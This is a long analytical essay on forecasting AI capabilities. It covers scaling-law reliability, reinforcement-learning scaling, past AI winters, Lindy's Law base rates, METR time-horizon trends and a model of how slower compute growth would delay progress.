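Researchers disagree about how often this matters. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, bounced around, showed no trend or got worse with scale. Details of the experiment could also change the pattern. Scores on one common-sense test improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another, although both trained models on the same text.

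Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Earlier forecasters usually predicted error from compute and then scores from error, which let mistakes accumulate. This team at Apple predicted scores from compute directly:

−log Q = A/C^α

Across 12 tests, forecasts of the share of questions answered correctly were off by about 2 percentage points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of maths word problems. Scores on multiple-choice tests were adjusted for guessing.

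Those are good forecasts, but they cover the easier part of the problem. A factor of 6.7 is about 14 months of growth at the fivefold rate. The team also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were too noisy. Leaving them out is sensible for planning a training run, but it means the method cannot forecast abilities that no existing model shows yet, and many threat models are about such abilities.

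The forecasts are also for models straight out of pretraining, and developers now change models a great deal after that stage. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of openly available, fully trained models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed for a given amount of pretraining compute. That ceiling held for models released in the following months on four of six tests, mostly of knowledge and general reasoning. In maths, newer models kept beating it with no more pretraining compute. Predictions based on pretraining compute can therefore be fairly reliable for some abilities but far too low for others. Maths is also where developers have focused much of their reinforcement learning.

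### Ord on reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning is behind much of the recent improvement, how well it scales matters more than how well pretraining scales. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that it scales poorly. He used two charts OpenAI published of the maths competition scores of o1, its first reasoning model. One plots the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used for reasoning on each question.

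The score rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with thinking time. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised it from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore need about 10,000 times as much training. Ord then compared this with pretraining, where a hundredfold increase is about the step from one GPT generation to the next. On earlier estimates, matching that step would take about a thousandfold increase in thinking time, and therefore a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

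Developers could greatly increase the compute used for reinforcement learning at first because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, then increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used for training after general pretraining has already caught up with that used for pretraining. Ord concluded that most of the remaining gains would come from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

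Ord's estimate depends heavily on one company's charts for one early model on one exam. Readers who disagreed with him pointed to newer experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025), where simple methods hit a ceiling but a more careful recipe improved predictably as compute grew. In their view, Ord had measured an immature technique. Others asked whether the new recipe was more efficient than he had assumed, which is a fair question because performance can improve predictably but slowly.

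The trend in cost is less discouraging than Ord's argument suggests. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, in a little over three years, a hundred times as much thinking would cost no more than today's amount costs now. Prices for reaching a given test score have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, though part of that drop comes from competition between sellers.

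Ord may well be right about the slope, but the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every few months after he wrote. It is not publicly known how much of that growth came from more reinforcement learning, better training methods or longer thinking.

### The plateau claims of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many people made the broader claim that LLMs had stopped improving. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), Carlini recalls people saying that nothing would be better than GPT-4, shortly before reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 proved them wrong.

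Carlini, a computer security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, did not think this settled the matter. GPT-4.5 had just come out and was only slightly better than GPT-4 on almost every test, which he took as a possible sign of slowing. He thought LLMs might beat human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. In the 1960s, someone extrapolating from the Moon landings could reasonably have expected a Moon base, but then funding was cut.

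He also asked sceptics to name in advance something LLMs would never do, and to change their minds if LLMs did it. His own hardest example was producing new knowledge, which he thought LLMs might never do, but by 2026 they had. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can blow up in finite time. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and a computer has checked that proof.

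Disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted renewed claims that progress had plateaued, but scores on tests designed to expose the weaknesses of LLMs have since risen sharply. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, it scored 95.8%, compared with the 3% that Chollet and colleagues reported for o3 in May 2025.

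The claim that LLM-based systems had stopped improving was wrong. Sutskever's claim about pretraining is harder to judge, because the later gains came from a mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the model. The 30-point difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups shows how much that software can matter. The past two years strongly support forecasts that assume more compute applied to methods like today's, but offer much less support for forecasts that assume larger pretraining runs alone.

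### What the sceptics still claim

Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* in June 2026, in which he calls the word "plateau" "a poor choice born of sloppy thinking". He now claims that LLMs may or may not keep getting better at some things, but will always be bad at certain others that are necessary for transformative AI. He compares this to a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. A chess engine could improve forever and never score above 50%.

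The 2026 results don't refute the narrower claim, because LLMs could succeed at maths, code and games and still have a permanent weakness elsewhere. The narrower claim is also harder to test. Byrnes has chosen not to publish his full reasons because he worries they could speed up dangerous AI development. This is consistent with his views, but it leaves outsiders without the clear line Carlini asked for, so they can only watch whether the list of things LLMs are bad at keeps shrinking.

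Sceptics often cite the AAAI survey described in the previous section, in which 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The 475 respondents, mostly academics, were self-selected, so they may not represent the whole field.

The phrase "current AI approaches" was ambiguous in early 2025. A respondent might have taken it to mean larger pretraining runs, or might have included the reasoning models that had appeared a few months earlier. These readings lead to very different predictions, and only the first fits comfortably with what has happened since. The association published the report in March 2025, so the answers are at least 21 months old and predate every 2026 result mentioned here. They are decent evidence that doubt about scaling was mainstream among researchers at the time, but they are badly out of date as evidence about what AI can do next.

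### How fast the inputs are growing

The supply of computing power is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

Chip production is growing much more slowly than the largest training runs, which grow fivefold each year. This gap can last for a while, because a company can give one run a larger share of its chips or run it for longer. But if both rates continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest run would double every year, reaching 32 times its current level after five years. Unless chip production speeds up, training runs will have to grow more slowly, which would push back forecasts based on the old rate.

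Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI also estimated in November 2026 that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. It expects that pace to slow as well. This matters if Ord is right that future gains will come mainly from longer thinking.

Money may be a tighter limit than chips. A leading training run costs $500 million today. If that cost grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for hardware investment, it would reach almost $50 billion in five years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman already ranks data centre construction among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Data centres also need a lot of power. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at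 946 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The old dispute between Kaplan and Hoffmann still matters because it affects how much data developers need. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations would train a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens of text, almost twice the 10^13 or so tokens of high-quality text on the public internet. The next tenfold increase in compute would require more than three times as much text under Hoffmann's law, but less than twice as much under Kaplan's. Developers can repeat text, train on images and video, or choose a larger model than Hoffmann's law recommends, though each option makes training somewhat less efficient. Genewein and colleagues think the shortage may be fairly easy to overcome if models learn from data they generate themselves by acting in simulations and in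 the real world. But this is reinforcement learning, so how much it helps depends on how well reinforcement learning scales.

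## What AI winters and earlier changes of method show

People have extrapolated from promising AI systems before. Histories of the field usually describe two "AI winters", conventionally dated 1974 to 1980 and the late 1980s to about 2000, when funding and interest fell sharply. Sceptics often cite these winters as a reason to expect LLMs to stall. But in the 2010s, neural networks did far better than most people expected.

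### The 1970s

Two founders of AI made bold early forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person by the mid- to late 1970s, according to The Conversation.

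Machine translation was an early test. In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 hand-picked Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. American agencies then funded a decade of work on translating Russian technical papers into English that would read as if an American scientist had written it. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise those agencies. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee reported that readers of raw machine translations of physics papers scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations and read 21% more slowly. Georgetown's system needed human editors, and the edited text took slightly longer to produce and cost more than an ordinary translation. Some systems could not tell which meaning of a word the author intended,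 so they translated the Russian word for "onion" as "onion/bow".

ALPAC also printed some of the 1954 sentences beside recent output, and the older ones were easier to read. In *ALPAC* (1996), John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, calls this comparison a major flaw in the report, because the 1954 program only had to handle a restricted set of sentences and some of the newer systems were still prototypes. He agrees that the recent translations were poor. Even if the comparison was unfair, it shows why the 1954 demonstration was weak evidence about translating ordinary text.

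The report ended most American funding for machine translation for about 20 years. A few projects carried on into the 1970s, but Georgetown's had already lost its funding in 1963. ALPAC wanted some research on language to continue, and its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, some of it on large projects because small experiments had been so misleading.

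Neural networks suffered a similar loss of confidence. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, is a distant ancestor of today's models, and Rosenblatt hoped it might eventually make decisions and translate languages. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such networks could not compute some very simple functions. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum is above a threshold θ. With weights w₁ and w₂, it would need

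θ ≥ 0, w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

This is impossible because if both weights are above θ, their sum is above 2θ, which is at least θ. More data or computing power cannot help.

An extra layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect that at least one input is on while another detects that both are. But nobody in the 1960s had a good way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert, who were right about the perceptron itself, wrongly expected extensions of it to be "sterile". In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error, and LLM developers still use it.

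For most of the 1970s and early 1980s, neural network researchers struggled to get funding. The proofs were only part of the reason. Mikel Olazaran argues in *Social Studies of Science* that people came to see the book as a final refutation because a rival approach was gaining money and authority. That approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules that people write.

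Symbolic AI had its own problem with scale, which the mathematician James Lighthill called the combinatorial explosion in a review for Britain's Science Research Council (*Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). If a program has 10 options at every step, looking 6 steps ahead means checking a million sequences, and looking 12 steps ahead means a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Lighthill concluded that the explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers, and that programs succeeded only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the problem.

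Lighthill was right to be cautious. Scientists had written to him predicting all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He thought a general-purpose problem-solving program was as remote as ever, and none existed by 2000. He was also right to doubt that the methods behind SHRDLU, a program that conversed impressively about toy blocks on a simulated table, would extend to the wider world. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later said he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue. But Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so his report doesn't support the view that machines will never have general intelligence.

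British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. According to Haigh, the council had commissioned the report specifically to justify cutting off the main British AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. In 1973, the US Congress barred ARPA, the military research agency, from funding work with no direct military use. Congress acted out of Vietnam-era worry about military influence on universities, not because of any result in AI.

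Haigh denies that this period was a winter. The main American association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, so the cuts seem to have hurt a few elite laboratories while the field expanded. His figures are good evidence that people did not abandon AI, but not that its methods were working. Haigh agrees that the methods failed to deliver what Simon had promised.

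### Expert systems and the 1980s

Dendral, one of the few programs Lighthill praised, worked out the structure of chemicals using detailed knowledge from chemists. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the project, turned this approach into a general strategy, claiming that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. An expert system stores such rules in a list, and a separate program applies them to each new case. The best-known example, XCON, checked and completed customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM (2024).

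By 1985, companies were investing around $1 billion a year in AI, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Start-ups sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language researchers used for most AI programs. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, partly to let people use computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum presented the project as a major economic threat, and the United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, spending about $1 billion on it over ten years.

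Strategic Computing is probably the closest precedent for conditioning on scaling. Its planners assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Hardware improved enormously, but the abilities of expert systems reached a plateau. They gained little from faster chips because their main bottleneck was the human labour of interviewing experts, writing rules and updating them. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, a number few other companies could afford. The systems also could not learn, and they became unreliable as soon as a case fell outside their rules.

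The Cyc project tried to scale up the rules themselves. Its leader, Doug Lenat, estimated that writing an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge would take 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Haigh reports that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never became able to learn the rest on its own. This bet on scale failed, but its threshold was Lenat's guess, whereas forecasts about LLMs start from measured gains at each increase in size.

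The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same software for far less money. At the end of that year DARPA, the military research agency, gave up on its flagship self-driving vehicle, and later moved its computing money elsewhere. The Fifth Generation project ended without reaching its original goals. In 1984, Yale professor Drew McDermott had described almost exactly this sequence as a worst case that he thought unlikely.

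Much of the work survived under other names. Database companies added rule processing to their products, and the vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving cars. Speech recognition, which Strategic Computing also funded, progressed well throughout. Neural network researchers carried on under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". A leading 1983 AI textbook had dismissed their approach in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded.

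### Deep learning and transformers

In 2012 a neural network with many layers won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had 26%. The network's core ideas were decades old, but researchers could now train much larger networks on graphics chips and more than a million labelled images. The small networks of the 1980s had been a poor guide to how well large ones would work.

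More successes followed, and in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh writes that AI's surprises were suddenly coming "on the upside". One example was Go, which has far too many possible continuations to search in full. DeepMind's program reached the highest level because it had learned which moves were worth considering. Training had supplied the knowledge that Lighthill thought people would have to provide, which partly answered his concern about combinatorial explosion.

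The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, made it much easier to use more computing power. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time, so developers could not easily divide the work among many chips. A transformer processes all the words of a training passage in parallel. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation, where ALPAC had seen no prospect of success, and it set new records. Within a few years it had replaced the older designs in most language work, which left some AI safety research focused on kinds of system that were no longer leading.

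Translation networks were still improving quickly when the transformer overtook them. This is a counterexample to Scott Alexander's claim in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the Astral Codex Ten post discussed earlier, that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still improve with scale. A company may be reluctant to commit its largest training run to an untested idea, but the transformer began as a comparatively cheap experiment inside a company whose existing method worked well.

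Haigh's judgement of LLMs shows how easily someone who knows this history can be too pessimistic. In early 2025 he argued that LLMs are unlikely to produce new ideas because they build text one word at a time from patterns in their training data. He supported this with altered versions of a famous probability puzzle, on which ChatGPT confidently gave the wrong advice. The failures were real, but within two years AI had produced the new mathematical proofs described in the previous section.

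### How much the winters imply about LLMs

Two booms are a very small sample, so the estimated chance that the next boom ends in a bust depends heavily on whether the 1970s count as a winter. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, puts that chance at (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of busts in n past booms. Two busts in two booms gives 75%. If Haigh is right that the 1970s brought no real winter, there was only one bust, and the estimate drops to 50%.

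Funding and sales around the AI winters also did not closely track AI's technical limits. Congress restricted ARPA for political reasons, and Lisp machines failed because other computers got better. Conversely, investment in expert systems kept rising for years after their weaknesses should have been apparent. A funding crash today would probably slow progress, since training runs are so expensive, but it would not by itself show that LLMs had reached a plateau.

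Today's industry is also very different. Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, over 80 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation. In the 1970s, AI had almost no products to sell and depended on a handful of government agencies. AI companies now have large revenues from paying customers, so they could continue some research even if investors lost interest. But they might not be able to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year, because that relies on investors expecting much larger revenues later.

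Senator sees three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, as with expert systems; a gradual settling into realistic uses; or success on a scale that justifies the excitement, as with the internet. He thinks the second is most likely for LLMs, though he does not rule out the others. He supports his caution with an estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing. Those failures resemble the 1980s, when many firms bought expert systems they could not use. But the estimate predates the gains of 2026, and a failed pilot may reflect a company's poor planning more than the model's limits.

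The strongest reason to expect a different outcome this time is that LLMs work outside narrow conditions, where earlier systems failed. Translation programs got worse when they moved from a few chosen sentences to ordinary text, SHRDLU could handle only its table of blocks, and expert systems broke down outside their rules. LLMs already handle open-ended text from millions of users, and their scores have kept rising on tests created after the models were designed. A weaker version of the old problem remains, because the tests that show the fastest progress use tidy, self-contained tasks. The history is a good reason to discount those results somewhat when predicting performance in messy jobs, but a weak reason to expect progress to stop.

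### Alexander's base rate

Alexander uses history to estimate when a new paradigm might arrive if LLMs are not enough. He treats AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back the last common ancestor of LLMs and transformative AI would be. He expects transformative AI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and he thinks it will probably use deep learning too. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of LLMs, thinks the answer may be a form of deep learning other than LLMs, which would require an advance about as big as the transformer. Gary Marcus, another critic, wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as big as deep learning.

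Alexander then applies Lindy's Law to the age of each advance. By the formula given earlier, a method that has led for a years has an a/(a + t) chance of leading for more than t further years. To derive this, suppose the method leads for T years in total and we observe it at a random moment in that period. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The method lasts more than t further years if T is greater than a + t, which means that a/T is below a/(a + t). Because a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of that is a/(a + t).

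Setting this to 1/2 gives a median of t = a. Setting it to 3/4 gives t = a/3, the time by which there is a 25% chance that the method has given way.

| Size of advance needed | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
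| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The dates are from Alexander's list, though he gives estimates only for the transformer and deep learning. The answer depends mostly on which row one picks, and the formula does not determine that choice. The distribution also has a very long tail, with a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for an advance as big as the transformer.

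The derivation wrongly treats 2026 as a random moment in the transformer's period of dominance, since far more people work on AI now than in 2017. If each unit of research effort is equally likely to produce a replacement, and effort doubles every three years (an invented rate), the chance that the transformer has been replaced reaches 50% in under three years instead of nine. Alexander makes a similar point and regards his figures as an upper bound on the wait. He also considers the objection that easy discoveries run out, and replies that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, keeping the time between advances roughly constant. That may be true, but he offers no data for it.

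The list of landmarks was also chosen in hindsight. It includes the multilayer perceptron, which few people in 1967 thought important, and leaves out expert systems, which many people in 1985 considered the breakthrough of the age. Someone using the rule in 1985 would therefore have counted from the wrong event. Even with the right event, the rule can do badly. In 2009, 42 years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given about a 2% chance of an equally important advance within a year, yet Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010.

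If big advances arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the formula is also different. The years since the last advance are irrelevant, and the chance of another within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average gap. Alexander's dates put 43 years between the multilayer perceptron and deep learning, and 7 years between deep learning and the transformer. If m is 25 years, the average of those gaps, the chance reaches 25% after about seven years. If m is 7 years, the more recent gap, it reaches 25% after about two. Alexander's three years is within that range, but two gaps are too few to show which end is more accurate.

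## How slower growth in computing power changes forecasts

Lindy's Law does not account for how much computing power developers have. Many forecasters prefer to extend a measured trend, often the trend in METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that the AI completes at a chosen success rate. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% should succeed about half the time on tasks that take the expert two hours. The AI is usually several times faster than the expert on the tasks it completes, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can work alone.

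### How METR measures the horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as:

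p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

p(T) is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time T, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is 1/2), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b were 1 (an invented value), an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours.

A 50% horizon averages over very uneven results. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

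In January, METR (2026) re-estimated many horizons with a larger set of tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
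| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because few tasks were long enough for the model to fail them. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the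 designs useful.

METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. With the newer tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These rates are more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could still shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) found in March that reasonable alternatives to its curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

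Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also not mean the same gain in ability each time. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 probably came from crossing this easy stretch, but not all of it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already past it, and the horizon then grew about twelvefold in a year, doubling roughly every 100 days.

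Forecasts are very sensitive to the doubling time. AI's time horizon would have to double 3.8 times to go from 12 hours to a working month of about 167 hours. Counting from February 2026, that would take until early 2028 with a doubling time of 196 days, or until January 2027 with one of 89 days. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, after raising the figure slightly to allow for faster recent growth. Within weeks, the horizon had reached 12 hours.

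### From compute growth to horizon growth

Anyone who extends this line assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Computing power grew exponentially over the same years, so extending the line also means forecasting investment, chips and electricity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out how the time horizon would change if growth in computing power slowed.

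They first assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. Let g stand for the growth rate of whatever its subscript names, measured in logarithms. Then:

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which use computing power of their own, E. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

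dA/dt = kA^(1−β)E^λ

The constant λ measures how much faster research goes when developers can run more experiments. The constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

g_A = kE^λ / A^β

If experimental compute E grows steadily, E^λ and A^β end up growing at the same rate. When E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes A^β grow faster. When E^λ grows more slowly, the reverse happens. Equal growth means βg_A = λg_E, so g_A = (λ/β)g_E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at today's growth rates, half of any gap between the two rates closes within months.

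If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, substituting gives their main result:

g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

The coefficient of g is constant as long as γ is. They infer that γ has been constant because compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Halving the growth rate here means going from fourfold a year to twofold, because two years of twofold growth make a fourfold increase. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI from earlier work by Anson Ho and Whitfill, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89. The horizon would then double every 6.8 months if compute grew fourfold a year, close to METR's original estimate of seven, and every 13.6 months if compute grew twofold. If compute stopped growing,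 algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly.

### The evidence and the projected delay

The derivation holds only if γ stays the same as models grow, which Whitfill and colleagues tested on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use almost the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come from compute alone. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

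The analysis used 30 data points, each pairing a model with a benchmark. It gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The points levelled off at the top, possibly because the larger Llama models had more parameters but no more training text. Adjusting for this with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula raised the R² to 0.949.

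This is modest support. Most of the horizons are estimates from scores on other benchmarks, and METR measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than usual. A slightly curved line, with γ falling as compute grows, fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. A high R² is also weak evidence that a line will hold beyond its data, as the dispute over model size showed.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast date for AI that completes one-month tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon,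 so more of its growth must happen after the slowdown begins. If γ falls as compute grows, the delays lengthen further, and even one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

Spending in 2026 can't show whether the slowdown projected for 2028 will happen, but there is little sign that the money is running out early. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue pays for computing power, but chip supply limits how much companies can buy, and sales of AI chips are growing much more slowly than revenue.

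The projected dates are now more outdated than the projected budget. The 2029 baseline assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every seven months from its 2025 level. Even at that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach one-month tasks in early 2028, about when compute growth is expected to slow. Under the model's assumptions, a slowdown would then barely delay this milestone, but it would delay longer tasks. The horizon would reach tasks of a working year, about 2,000 hours, in early 2032 instead of early 2030 if the growth rate of compute halved at the start of 2028.

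A bigger problem for the model is that the horizon has been growing about twice as fast as before, without a similar increase in the growth rate of compute. The forecast relies on a fixed ratio between the two, and that ratio has changed. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the change to the rapid build-up of reinforcement learning from a small base, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. That is plausible, and it would make the older ratio valid again. The other main explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which the model rules out.

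### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. They call this assumption contestable and acknowledge that it excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In such an explosion, AI improves its own algorithms, the improved AI does research faster, and the cycle continues without more chips. For example, if research speed first doubled after 12 months and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, it would increase without limit within two years.

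They also give a version in which research depends on both compute and labour, L:

g_A = (λ/β)[(1 − α)g_E + αg_L]

Here α is the weight on labour, which Ho and Whitfill put at about 0.67 for OpenAI. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation counts only human staff, and labour could grow far faster if AI systems do the research. With the same values, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the horizon would keep growing at its old pace if effective research labour grew nearly sevenfold a year.

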